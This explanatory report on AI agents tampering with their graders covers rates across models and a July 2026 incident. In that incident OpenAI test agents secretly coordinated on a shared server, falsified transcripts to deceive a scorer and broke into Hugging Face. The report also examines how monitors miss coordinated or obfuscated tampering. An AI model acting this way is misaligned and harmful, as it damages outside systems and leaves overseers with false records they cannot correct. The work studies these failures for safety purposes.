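Anthropic's 2024 experiment offers the clearest evidence that training can create a tendency to tamper, because only the model trained on the gaming tasks tampered. Adding harmlessness training did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training away the flattery the model had first learned reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the base model, used them in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four task families. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause but not the only possible one, because all of the models' training after the base differed. That explanation also fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 became more responsive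 to its grader during a reinforcement learning run.

Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed the same pattern when Thaman divided them into "production-aligned" models and models shaped mainly by reinforcement learning. The division is loose because developers use reinforcement learning on both kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (exploit rate zero) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) are in different groups, but they also differ in age and in much else about their training.

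### Whether more capable models hack more

If the defect view is right, every reward-seeking agent should become more inclined to tamper as it becomes more capable. The studies have conflicting results on whether this is happening, partly because capability affects their measures differently.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But their cheating rate is a pass rate, so it leaves out failed attempts. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails is counted as not cheating, so the measured rate can rise with skill even if the willingness to cheat stays the same.

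SpecBench has the opposite bias, in favor of more capable models. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between a model's pass rates on visible and hidden tests, and found that models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge had smaller gaps. But nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was close to the share of hidden tests that a model failed. The finding therefore shows little more than that better models write better software. The gap was also larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

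In Thaman's data, task success and exploit rate are weakly correlated across the 13 models, at about 0.26. The correlation rises to about 0.6 without Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had high success and no recorded exploits. Thirteen models are too few to establish whether task success and exploit rate are related, but Zhong and colleagues found the same exception.

More recent evidence is also mixed. Claude Mythos Preview hacked less often than any previous Claude model on the impossible coding tasks, according to the notes on its system card. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a greater tendency to take unrequested actions than GPT-5.5 had, although the rates were low. Cursor's audit found that more capable models generally hacked more, but Rogero notes that GPT models were the exception. In an assessment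 of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

The evidence does not show that agents generally tamper more, or less, as they become more capable. Capability helps an agent find and carry out a hack, but it also helps the agent finish the task honestly, and developers can change the balance through training. The drop within the Claude family is hard to reconcile with the idea that susceptibility must rise with capability, unless the newer models have become better at hiding what they do.

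A fleet's tampering rate can rise even if newer models are less susceptible, because developers give better models harder work. In Thaman's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exploited 0.6% of standard tasks and 3.4% of hard ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited no standard tasks and 1.8% of hard ones. A developer who switched from the older model to the newer one while moving from standard tasks to hard ones would see the rate triple from 0.6% to 1.8%. If they looked only at the overall rate, they could wrongly blame the new model, even though it did better on both kinds of task. These rates are too small to compare precisely.

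### One model, many rates

The measurements of o3 show how little a model's name says about its rate:

| Conditions | Reward hacking by o3 |
|---|---|
| HCAST software tasks | 0.7% |
| Thaman's standard tasks | 11.8% |
| Impossible SWE-bench tasks, with an option to stop | 12% |
| Thaman's hard tasks | 19.6% |
| RE-Bench research tasks | Over 30% |
| Impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, strict instructions | 33% |
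| Impossible SWE-bench tasks, no option to stop | 49% |
| Impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, loose instructions | Over 85% |
| One RE-Bench task | 100% |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the studies counted different units and METR tested an earlier version of o3 in most of its runs. But instructions and the option to stop had large effects within a single study. The option to stop can also change how models rank. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about equally often on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, but when both had the option to stop, GPT-5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 4.1.

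Because the rate of tampering depends on the task, there is no single base rate for AI agents in general, or even for one model. A particular fleet can still have a base rate over a stated period. Suppose a fleet runs on o3, with 5% of its runs on tasks resembling RE-Bench and the rest on tasks resembling HCAST. If o3 hacks in 30% of the first group and 0.7% of the second, the fleet would hack in about 2.2% of its runs. If half of the runs were on tasks resembling RE-Bench, the figure would be about 15%, with no change to the model.

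A rate per exposure is more useful to other operators if the exposure is described in enough detail. "An impossible task with an editable test" is too vague, because the rate can change severalfold depending on the wording of the prompt, whether the agent has the option to stop, and, as Vaid found, whether a teammate's cheat was accepted. An operator would also need to know which exposures its agents meet. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment that appeared in its cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution to those tests.

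## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident read as an outbreak

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with each other, worked together to deceive the program they expected to score them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and no human had told them to attack Hugging Face. The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, which two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist carried out over six days at OpenAI.

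When many people fall ill at once, epidemiologists try to find out whether they share a source, such as a contaminated well, or are infecting one another. The same question applies to the agents, because closing the well does little about an infection that people pass on, which calls for isolating patients instead.

### The setting

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, because the weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This share may be lower than the estimated 30–40% because agents had obtained some flags by other routes.

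From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Each had its own isolated computer, but all could fetch software from the same server. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company's monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports preliminary experiments showing that the production software and instructions can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise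 infrastructure during ExploitGym, which suggests that the setting mattered a great deal.

### Earlier message boards and the first case

The behaviour had begun two months earlier. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the software server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into an unauthorised message board. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a server outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They had the server rebuilt on July 6, which erased the board.

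Testing resumed the next day. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, about 20 hours after the first agents in METR's records started, agents were again leaving each other messages on the server. At about 23:00, an agent that had not seen those messages started a separate board, which became the main one. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and posted a request for help.

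An epidemiologist would call this agent the index case of the main board, the first case that investigators identified. It was not the origin of the whole outbreak, because agents had independently started two boards within about six hours, after the rebuild erased the earlier messages. The rebuild did not change the model's weights, the impossible tasks or the agents' access to a shared server, so these are the most likely reasons the idea came back.

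The habit of communicating may also have carried over from the earlier boards through the weights. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training then reinforced the habit. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. In *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, the software developer Willison (2026) suspects that the key to the incident is that the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model.

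If so, rewarding the successes of agents in May and June changed the weights that the July agents ran on, so the earlier agents influenced the later ones without leaving them a message. This is more like inheritance than infection. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model trained without the boards, and METR's investigation did not cover the causes in training.

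### How the board grew

METR counted the agents that had posted on the main board in its first hours:

| Time since the first message | Agents that had posted | New agents per hour | Messages, excluding files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | about 18 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | about 8 | 1,953 |

By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

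Fewer than half as many agents joined the board in the second three hours as in the first. If each agent on the board had recruited others at a steady rate, the number would have risen. A likely explanation is that many stuck agents were already searching the server when the first message appeared and found it quickly, leaving fewer to join later. This pattern fits a common source better than a chain of infections, although two counts are weak evidence.

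The later growth is harder to interpret because OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and some of the increase came from them and would have happened even if the board had not become more attractive. The totals are also not enough to calculate a reproduction number, because every post could reach every reader and nobody has published a count of how many agents each post influenced.

### What the agents were trying to do

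Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the intended weakness. They did not simply submit it, because they believed from reading the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also examine their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag.

They therefore looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the scorer. Some tried to change the programs they were supposed to attack, while others worked on their own records or the grading process. These projects count as attempted reward tampering, and METR believes they made up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began.

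OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the effort gained them nothing. They were acting on what they believed about their grader, as o3 did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

The number of agents that tampered depends on what counts as a case. In METR's set of about 1,300 transcripts, at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, using a looser definition that included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts (at least 96) contained records the agent had falsified. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, though all the falsifications it found were small and obvious tests.

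OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two reports may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

The falsified records also provide some of the clearest evidence that agents copied one another. At least three agents seem to have falsified a record on their own, but other agents did not adopt their methods. On the afternoon of July 9, another agent posted ready-to-use code. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records. METR reconstructed the times, so the order of the earliest cases is uncertain.

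### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for data that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. It posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and another agent confirmed the result. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part in total.

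METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' past work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

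The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Even if the classifications are right, the low figures for assignments and helping do not show that the other agents acted independently, because an agent might have learned of the attack from the board and joined for its own benefit.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both a cause the agents shared, the impossible task, and the example of its peers. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then went ahead after a message on the board told it to "GO" within six minutes.

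A few agents refused. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that left the board for similar reasons. Agents could also restrain each other. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

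### How it ended

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

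The board outlasted most of the agents that built it. A later group found it after July 13 and adopted a method of signing messages the earlier agents had developed. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found credentials and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests, and by the next day OpenAI had disabled the parts of the server used for messages.

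People and outside events therefore ended the outbreak, and nobody can tell whether it would have died out on its own. The July 19 case also shows that an agent can affect others after it stops running, as a patient can by leaving germs on a door handle. Stopping every active agent would not have removed this risk.

### Evidence for a common source

The impossible tasks have the strongest statistical link to the outbreak. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. These were only 22% of all tasks, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

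(93% / 198) ÷ (7% / 700) ≈ 47

If difficulty was the cause, making the unsolved tasks as easy as the others would have removed about 91% of the discussion. Part of the association may have come from how long agents ran, because an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps searching while it is stuck.

Time also complicates OpenAI's finding that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to take part in the board. Epidemiologists often see risk that rises with dose as a sign of cause and effect, but here agents with a larger reasoning budget also had more hours to come across the board. The participation rate per agent-hour would help separate the two explanations.

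Agents used the server for a great deal of cheating besides posting messages. It held about 18.8 million entries that did not look like intentional communication, and METR estimates from a random sample that over 90% of them were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Many of these entries may have been made by agents that also used the board.

The idea of searching Hugging Face also arose without the July board. On May 13, an agent in training reasoned on its own that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and used an exposed credential for the site to look for a file it needed.

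### Evidence for spread

A common source does not explain the attack's timing. The agents had the same weights, kinds of task and server on July 9 as on July 11, but most of them turned to Hugging Face only after one agent's discovery appeared on the board. Later steps in the attack also relied on credentials and methods that other agents had posted.

Assignments also spread. One agent had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. It received the founder's notes and began giving out work, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR checked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that led back to this agent. The true share could be from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200.

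Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results could help only other agents. A trigger that acted on each agent separately would not produce this behaviour. This behaviour also fits poorly with the idea that each agent maximises its own reward. However, some of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score, so they may have thought they were risking little.

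The most direct evidence of copying is a small change in how agents used the board, where several set up personal mailboxes within a few days. One agent made a mailbox on July 9, and nobody used it. Another had the same idea independently about five hours later. After a third mailbox appeared, an agent inspected it, reasoned that it would adopt the convention, and made its own within minutes.

The incident resembles cholera more than a poisoned well or a cold. People catch cholera from contaminated water, and patients also contaminate the water that others drink. Similarly, the shared server and the impossible tasks brought agents to the board, and their posts changed what later agents did.

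### What the 90% measures

The "over 90%" figure is the share of attackers among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, not among all of OpenAI's agents. The 700 or so attackers are a much smaller share of larger groups. METR does not give the exact number of agents launched, so the last two rows assume a figure.

| Group | Agents | Took part in the attack | Share |
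|---|---|---|---|
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 480 | over 90% |
| Took part in the board by July 13 | about 1,200 | about 700 | about 58% |
| All launched, if there were 20,000 | 20,000 | about 700 | 3.5% |
| All launched, if there were 50,000 | 50,000 | about 700 | 1.4% |

The 533 agents were unusual before the attack began. Most had probably been stuck on a task, and all had found the board and stayed. The group excludes agents that solved their tasks or gave up, so its 90% rate does not measure susceptibility among all the agents OpenAI launched. The 1.4% and 3.5% rates do not measure general susceptibility either, because most of the agents they cover never saw the board. Some agents outside the board may also have tried to tamper with their scores on their own, and METR's data cannot show how many.

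The way METR obtained its transcripts explains this gap. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It later searched for agents that had interacted with the board and added nearly 1,200 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. METR then picked 100 messages at random and linked 99 of them to agents in its collection. The collection therefore covers the board very well but contains almost no information about agents that never used it.

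The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators and the company agreed on the questions.

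Interpreting the research model's 95% share of the attackers also requires knowing what share of all launched agents ran on it. If that share was also 95%, its agents were no more likely to join than those on GPT-5.6 Sol, but if it was 50%, they were 19 times as likely. Agents that reached the board allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's search found 1,074 on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol, so about 62% of the former and 29% of the latter joined the attack. The research model therefore looks about twice as susceptible once an agent had found the board, unless a larger share of its agents happened to be running during the attack.

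### The missing comparison

To measure how much the board itself contributed, researchers need to compare agents that read it with similar agents that could not. OpenAI could start with its existing transcripts. No board was in use for most of the first day of testing, so the share of agents that tried to tamper with the scorer in those hours would estimate how often agents try this without a board. OpenAI could also compare agents before and after they found the board, though those that found it had often already been looking for a way to cheat.

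An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could run the tasks in a sealed environment and randomly assign which agents get an impossible task and which can read a copy of the board. If 20% of agents with impossible tasks tried to tamper without the board and 60% did so with it, the board would account for two-thirds of the attempts among its readers. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights, so researchers would have to use another model or get the company to release the original from quarantine.

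### Which view fits best

| View | What it explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the agent | Training rewarded cheating, and similar behaviour appeared in the tests | The large effect of the production software and instructions |
| Susceptibility with a rate | Agents with unsolved tasks and large budgets were more likely to take part | The jump from 20% to over 90% in the attack |
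| Shared fault | Message boards reappeared soon after OpenAI erased them | Agents' use of each other's discoveries and assignments |
| Contagion | The sudden turn to Hugging Face and the spread of shared code | Independent agents' repeated invention of message boards |

The evidence favours a combination of the last two views. A shared fault best explains how the outbreak began, and spread between agents best explains its size and the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence for a shared fault is somewhat stronger, because OpenAI unintentionally tested that explanation by erasing the board. The evidence for spread consists of timing and the agents' own reasoning, without a control group.

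Removing the research model would probably have made the outbreak much smaller but might not have prevented one. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, and the agents that regained control of the server on July 19 ran on yet another model. Blocking communication would have prevented most of the coordination, but thousands of agents would still have had impossible tasks and a reason to cheat alone.

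## Whether fleet monitoring can find the true rate

Nobody knows how many of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper in July 2026 without using the message board. Public health agencies have a similar problem with diseases that many patients never report. They respond with surveillance, which means continuously collecting data on cases. A surveillance system needs rules on whom to observe, what counts as a case and how to test for one. It also needs someone to decide how to respond to the results.

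### Which agents are watched

A monitor can only count cases in the sessions it covers, and the others may be quite different. Suppose a developer monitors 95% of its sessions and finds tampering in 0.1% of them. The other 5% are tests that run with the usual safeguards off, and agents tamper in 20% of those. The rate for the whole fleet is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

This is 11 times the rate the developer sees. OpenAI's July tests, which ran without its usual monitoring, were a gap of this kind.

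Developers don't always know which sessions belong in the count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

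*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed measures that would make such searches easier. An agent identifier tells others that they are dealing with an AI agent and can carry information about it, such as who is responsible for it. An activity log records what the agent receives and does. A developer studying tampering can use identifiers to count agents, and that count is the denominator of the tampering rate. If the identifiers also record the model version and instructions, the developer can calculate a separate rate for each. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to shared systems outside the agents, which could trace an action to a person or company and help undo harm. The 2024 paper also discusses the risks to privacy and the power that such records could give whoever holds them.

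A log is useful only if agents cannot rewrite it. In July, some agents falsified records of their own work. METR argued in October that the tools for observing agents should have the same protection as security-critical infrastructure.

### What counts as a case

Transluce's August 2026 study of coding sessions shows how many decisions go into defining a case. The study used a language model with written rules to judge whether an agent had weakened a check on its own work. Disabling a check counts as a case even if the agent later restores it. Skipping a check counts even if the agent argues that the check was irrelevant, but not if the user explicitly approved skipping it. Changing any of these rules would change the measured rate, even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

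None of these rules requires the judge to know why the agent acted, and neither does NIST's definition of cheating. Ignoring motives is sensible for counting, but readers can mistake a count of actions for a count of bad motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs. The figure fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. After counting, a developer therefore needs to investigate a sample of the cases to find out what caused them.

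### How good the test is

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of tampering sessions it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest sessions it does not flag. Suppose agents tamper in 1% of 10,000 sessions, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Did not tamper | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
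| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 1.89% of sessions, nearly twice the true rate. Only 90 of the 189 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 48%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged sessions that are free of tampering, is 99.9%.

The monitor's predictive value depends on how common tampering is in the fleet. If agents tampered in 10% of sessions, 91% of its flags would be correct, but at 0.1% only 8% would be. As a developer reduces tampering, a larger share of the flags will therefore be false alarms, and the people who check them may stop taking them seriously.

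The right response to a flag depends on this figure. Automatically stopping every flagged agent in the first example would interrupt 99 honest sessions to stop 90 dishonest ones. That may be acceptable if restarting causes little disruption. Retraining a model on unchecked flags would be riskier, because it would penalize honest work in over half of the examples.

### Correcting the count

If a developer knows the monitor's accuracy, it can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

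true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives

(0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89 = 1%

The correction recovers the true rate even though more than half of the flags are wrong. But if the monitor catches only 45% of tampering and the developer still believes it catches 90%, the monitor flags 45 real cases and 99 false ones, or 1.44% of sessions, and the formula returns about 0.5%. The developer would report about half the true rate and could not detect the mistake from the flags.

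Errors in specificity matter even more when tampering is rare. In each row below, the developer applies the formula with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

| True rate | True sensitivity | True specificity | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 1.89% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 45% | 99% | 1.44% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 98.5% | 2.39% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 1.09% | 0.1% |
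| 0.1% | 90% | 98.5% | 1.59% | 0.7% |

In the last row, an error of half a percentage point in the specificity makes the estimate almost seven times too high. To measure a rate of one in 1,000, a developer has to know the false alarm rate to within a small fraction of 0.1%. Checking the flags by hand solves much of this problem, because a reviewer can discard the false ones, but it doesn't find the cases the monitor missed.

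### Finding what the monitor misses

The most direct way to look for missed cases is to read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. At a sensitivity of 90%, 500 such sessions would contain an average of about 0.5 missed cases. At 45%, they would contain about 2.8, with a 94% chance of at least one. Carefully reading a few hundred sessions can therefore reveal that a monitor is much worse than its developer believes, provided the readers can recognise tampering. Confirming that a monitor is good takes longer, because at a sensitivity of 90% readers would need about 2,900 unflagged sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.

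Developers can also plant cases and count how many the monitor catches. Outsiders have done something close to this. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. Experts who are trying to get past a monitor probably succeed more often than an agent that edits a test because it is stuck, so their success rate is a warning about the worst case and can't simply go into the formula.

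Anthropic's wider search included a partial check of this kind. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Earlier searches had already found these four, so they may also be easier to find than any that remain.

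A second stage of review reduces false alarms but also loses some real cases. Transluce had a second model argue that each severe case was innocent before deciding whether to uphold it. Suppose a reviewer like this upholds 90% of the real flags in the table above and 5% of the false ones. This leaves 81 real cases and about five false ones, so about 94% of the remaining flags are correct, but the total of about 86 is below the true figure of 100. Transluce designed its procedure to avoid false positives among severe cases, and found that misleading omissions were hard to detect. Its rates of about 2% are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the sessions it examined.

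Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of missed cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose one monitor finds 60 confirmed cases, a second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The first monitor caught 30 of the second's 50, which suggests a sensitivity of 60% and a total of 60 / 0.6 = 100 cases. The two monitors found 80 different cases between them, so about 20 are missing. This method assumes that the monitors miss cases independently. Two monitors running on similar models may miss the same cases, which would make the lists overlap too much and the estimated total too low. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors among language models, which is a good reason to expect this problem.

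A developer could also measure the effect of tampering without a monitor, by locking the tests for a random half of its sessions and comparing the scores. NIST mentions a similar case at Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, which had caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The difference between locked and unlocked sessions would show how much tampering had raised the scores, including tampering that nobody had detected. It would not count failed attempts, and the comparison is valid only if the lock does not make honest work harder.

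### Patterns that no single transcript shows

A monitor that reads one agent's work at a time can miss a problem that exists only across a group of agents. Anderson cites GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for an espionage campaign in 2025. The hackers divided the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless on their own, and Anthropic's monitoring missed them. Anderson believes all current monitoring protocols examine the records of individual agents. In a later case, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated through public code repositories across separate test runs. The record of one run might show little more than an agent visiting an ordinary website.

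Fleet-level signals come from comparing sessions. Suppose the monitor that flags 189 of 10,000 sessions a day is running when 30 more agents copy a tampering trick in one afternoon. It catches 27 of them, raising the day's total to about 216. Ordinary variation produces a total that high about one day in 40, so the total alone would not be alarming. But if the log shows that 27 of the flagged sessions had opened the same obscure file shortly beforehand, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

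Similar wording can also reveal that one agent copied another, but instances of the same model tend to write alike even without contact. Investigators would need to compare the suspicious sessions with sessions on similar tasks whose agents could not have read each other's work. They would need to make the same comparison when suspicious sessions cluster in time, because a common trigger can also cause clusters.

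An outbreak can be easier to detect than a single case, but how much easier depends on whether the monitor's misses are independent. If it catches each of those 30 agents independently with a probability of 45%, the chance that it misses all of them is about one in 60 million. Because the agents are all using the same trick, the monitor might instead catch either all of them or none, and the chance that it misses all 30 is then 55%. Detection can be correlated across a fleet, just as tampering can. Signals that do not depend on recognising the trick, such as an unusual amount of traffic to one shared server, are most valuable in this situation.

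### When training or testing changes the measurement

Developers naturally want to train their models not to do what the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had one language model read the written reasoning of another that was learning to solve coding tasks, which caught reward hacking better than watching the second model's actions alone. They then reduced the training reward whenever the monitor found signs of hacking in the reasoning. With too much of this pressure, the model still hacked at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

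Suppose a model tampers in 10% of sessions and the monitor catches 90% of cases. After training against the monitor, the model tampers in 9% of sessions and the monitor catches 30% of cases. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate falls from 9% to 2.7%, a reduction of 70%, while actual tampering falls by 10%. Dividing the new measured rate by the old sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 3%, a third of the true rate. A developer has to measure the monitor's sensitivity again after each round of training, or keep a second monitor that is not used in training.

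This pressure can also arise by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the written reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company expects that enough of this pressure would make reasoning less informative, and it still aims to avoid grading models' reasoning.

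Models may also behave differently when tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated research work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined how well the models could tell such scenarios from real deployment, and how inclined they were to do so. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model tampers less when it suspects a test, planted cases and pre-release trials will both underestimate the rate.

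Tests built from real sessions are harder for a model to recognise. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automatic system then labelled the replies. OpenAI acknowledges that the resulting estimates are imperfect, partly because the mix of conversations changes over time. The method suits chatbots better than agents. An agent may tamper after hours of failed attempts, and replacing only its last step would leave the old model's earlier decisions in place.

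### Who is told and what follows

Surveillance can fail even after someone notices a case, as happened with the first message boards at OpenAI. A hospital that diagnoses cholera has to notify a public health authority because another hospital nearby may have a case too, and neither can see the pattern alone. AI companies now have some comparable reporting duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The part closest to tampering covers a model that deceives its developer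 in order to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. Enforcement powers are scheduled to follow a year later. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

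An agent that edits a unit test would rarely meet either definition. The rules may bring the most harmful cases to light, but they cannot supply a base rate, because nobody has to report how many sessions ran without an incident. A rise in reports could result from more tampering, a larger fleet or a better monitor. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near-misses, and the closest equivalent for AI would be a report of a tampering attempt that a lock stopped.

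METR has asked companies to go further than the law requires. It wants them to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major companies acted against their users' intentions, but that count also has no denominator.

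The proposed investigations would establish which safeguards were active and whether copies of the model colluded. They would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This work could take weeks or months, so a developer could investigate at most a few cases this way, and would still need ordinary monitoring to choose them.

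### Assessors inside the companies

Outside researchers cannot check a monitor's sensitivity without seeing the sessions it did not flag. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case for access. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development, and that such tests reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments.

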